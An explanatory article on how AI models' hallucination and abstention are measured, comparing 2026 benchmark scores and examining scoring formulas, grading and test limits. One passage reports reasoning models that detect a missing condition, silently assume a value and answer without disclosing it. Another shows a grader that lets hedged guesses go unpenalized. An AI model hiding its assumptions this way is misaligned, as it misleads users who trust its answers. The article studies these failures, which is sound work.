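For most of 2026, the leading models improved mainly by knowing more. When Fable 5 took first place in June with a score of 40, seven points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the lead mostly to higher accuracy. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* notes that the model ranked only 15th by hallucination rate.

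Fable 5.1 then answered more questions than Fable 5, but its net score did not improve because right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points as a share of all questions. Its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Users might prefer Fable 5.1 if they can check the answers, and Fable 5 if they would act on them unchecked.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a new version of 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores directly between versions. Most models score lower on the new questions, so the increase from 43 for Fable 5.1 to 67 for Fable 5.2 probably understates the improvement.

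The change should affect hallucination rates less than accuracy. A question that every model answers correctly counts towards accuracy but not towards the numerator or denominator of the hallucination rate, so removing it leaves that rate unchanged. The new and corrected questions could still raise or lower the rate.

Even allowing for this, Google's models changed a lot. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91%, which means that when the model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 91% of the time instead of declining to answer. It doesn't mean that 91% of all its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4% is so much lower that new questions are unlikely to explain the difference. More knowledge alone wouldn't explain it either, because the rate covers only questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Google has probably changed how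 it trains its models to respond when they are unsure.

A low hallucination rate does not show that a model is capable. On the old questions, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. On the new questions, the similarly small LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, 8%. Such small models can store few obscure facts, so they presumably declined nearly every question. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but not consistently less likely to hallucinate.

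Artificial Analysis includes both measures in its Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking, so developers now have a reason to care about them. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Kalai and colleagues proposed something similar for the main benchmarks.

However, the formula can lower a model's index for a right answer. Suppose a model with Fable 5.2's figures answers one more question in every hundred instead of declining it. If it gets that question wrong, its index falls by 0.24 points. If it gets it right, the index still falls by 0.04 points, because the hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20, which outweighs the gain in accuracy. The net score doesn't have this flaw, since a right answer always raises it.

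### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, so the test can't show how models handle questions that don't. *AbstentionBench*, released by researchers at Meta in June 2025, tested 20 models on such questions and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training focuses on. A carefully written instruction made models abstain more often but didn't solve the problem.

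Newer models have replaced those in the study. No AbstentionBench scores appear to have been published for the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether reasoning training still has this effect. Results on AA-Omniscience are a poor substitute. A model that readily admits it doesn't know an obscure date may still accept a false premise, because rejecting one requires it to question what the user has told it rather than recognise a gap in its own knowledge.

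Models often fail to abstain even when they have noticed that a question cannot be answered as written. Suppose a question asks for the total cost of four apples at $2 each and some pears at $3 each. A model may write in its reasoning trace that the number of pears is missing, assume that there were two, and answer $14. If the final response leaves out the assumption, the user cannot tell that the model made up the number of pears.

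*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studied reasoning models on mathematics problems that lacked the conditions needed to solve them. The models internally distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones but repeatedly failed to report that a problem was unsolvable. The paper proposes monitoring a model for signs that it has recognised the missing conditions and intervening while it is still reasoning. The training study AbstentionOPSD found the same gap between internal recognition and output in Qwen3-4B.

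More knowledge or more time to reason is unlikely to help a model that has already detected the flaw but fails to reflect it in its response. The smaller models that Nguyen and colleagues examined had this problem. If the reasoning trace mentions the flaw, a developer could use a second model to find the mention and add it to the final response.

### What developers report

Some developers test their models for factual errors themselves and publish the results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model three sets of factual questions without web search, graded each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and subtracted the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones. One set, 100Q-Hard, consists of difficult questions that people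 wrote for internal use. The card also has sections on factual errors in several languages and on false premises.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it abstained less often on factual questions than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Artificial Analysis found nearly the same change between Fable 5 (the public version of Mythos 5, with additional safeguards) and Fable 5.1.

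Newer models don't always abstain more. Claude Sonnet 5, however, hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's card for the model. Figures from different companies' cards are hard to compare because developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

### Where the figures may not apply

AA-Omniscience tells models that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but chatbot users rarely tell them this. Moon found that such wording strongly affects how often open models abstain, so models may guess more often in ordinary use than in this test.

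The lack of web search has a less predictable effect. A chatbot with a search engine can look up a fact that it never learned, but only if it recognises that it needs to. Search can also lead a model to repeat an error from a web page. The test measures neither effect, so a hallucination rate of 57% doesn't predict how often Fable 5.2 would be wrong with search available.

Questions with short answers are easy to mark, but they leave out much of what people ask models for. A model might decline to give a date when asked for it directly but invent one in a long biography. The questions are also all in English, and many come from American and British sources.

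Automatic grading can affect the scores too. Jackson and colleagues chose their first grader, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives did. Under its instructions, the grader marked "1.5" wrong if the reference answer was version 1.5.0 of a program, but it was more lenient with guesses that followed an admission of ignorance. If a model said that it didn't know who devised a thought experiment and then named two possible philosophers, the grader counted this as an abstention whether or not one of the names was right, so the model was not penalized for wrong guesses.

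Repeated runs of the same model gave nearly identical scores, but changes in grading can shift scores more. Fable 5 scored 40 in June 2026, and Artificial Analysis later listed it at 43 on the old question set. The difference is probably due to an August update, which Artificial Analysis (2026) said had slightly raised scores through more robust grading. The current version uses GPT-5.6 Luna as its grader, which is another reason to be careful when comparing its scores with earlier ones.

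Some answers credited to the Fable models came from Opus models, because Anthropic's safeguards send requests they flag as risky to an Opus model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Fable 5.2's leading score comes from a similar setup, so it describes the service a customer would use more accurately than it describes the model alone.
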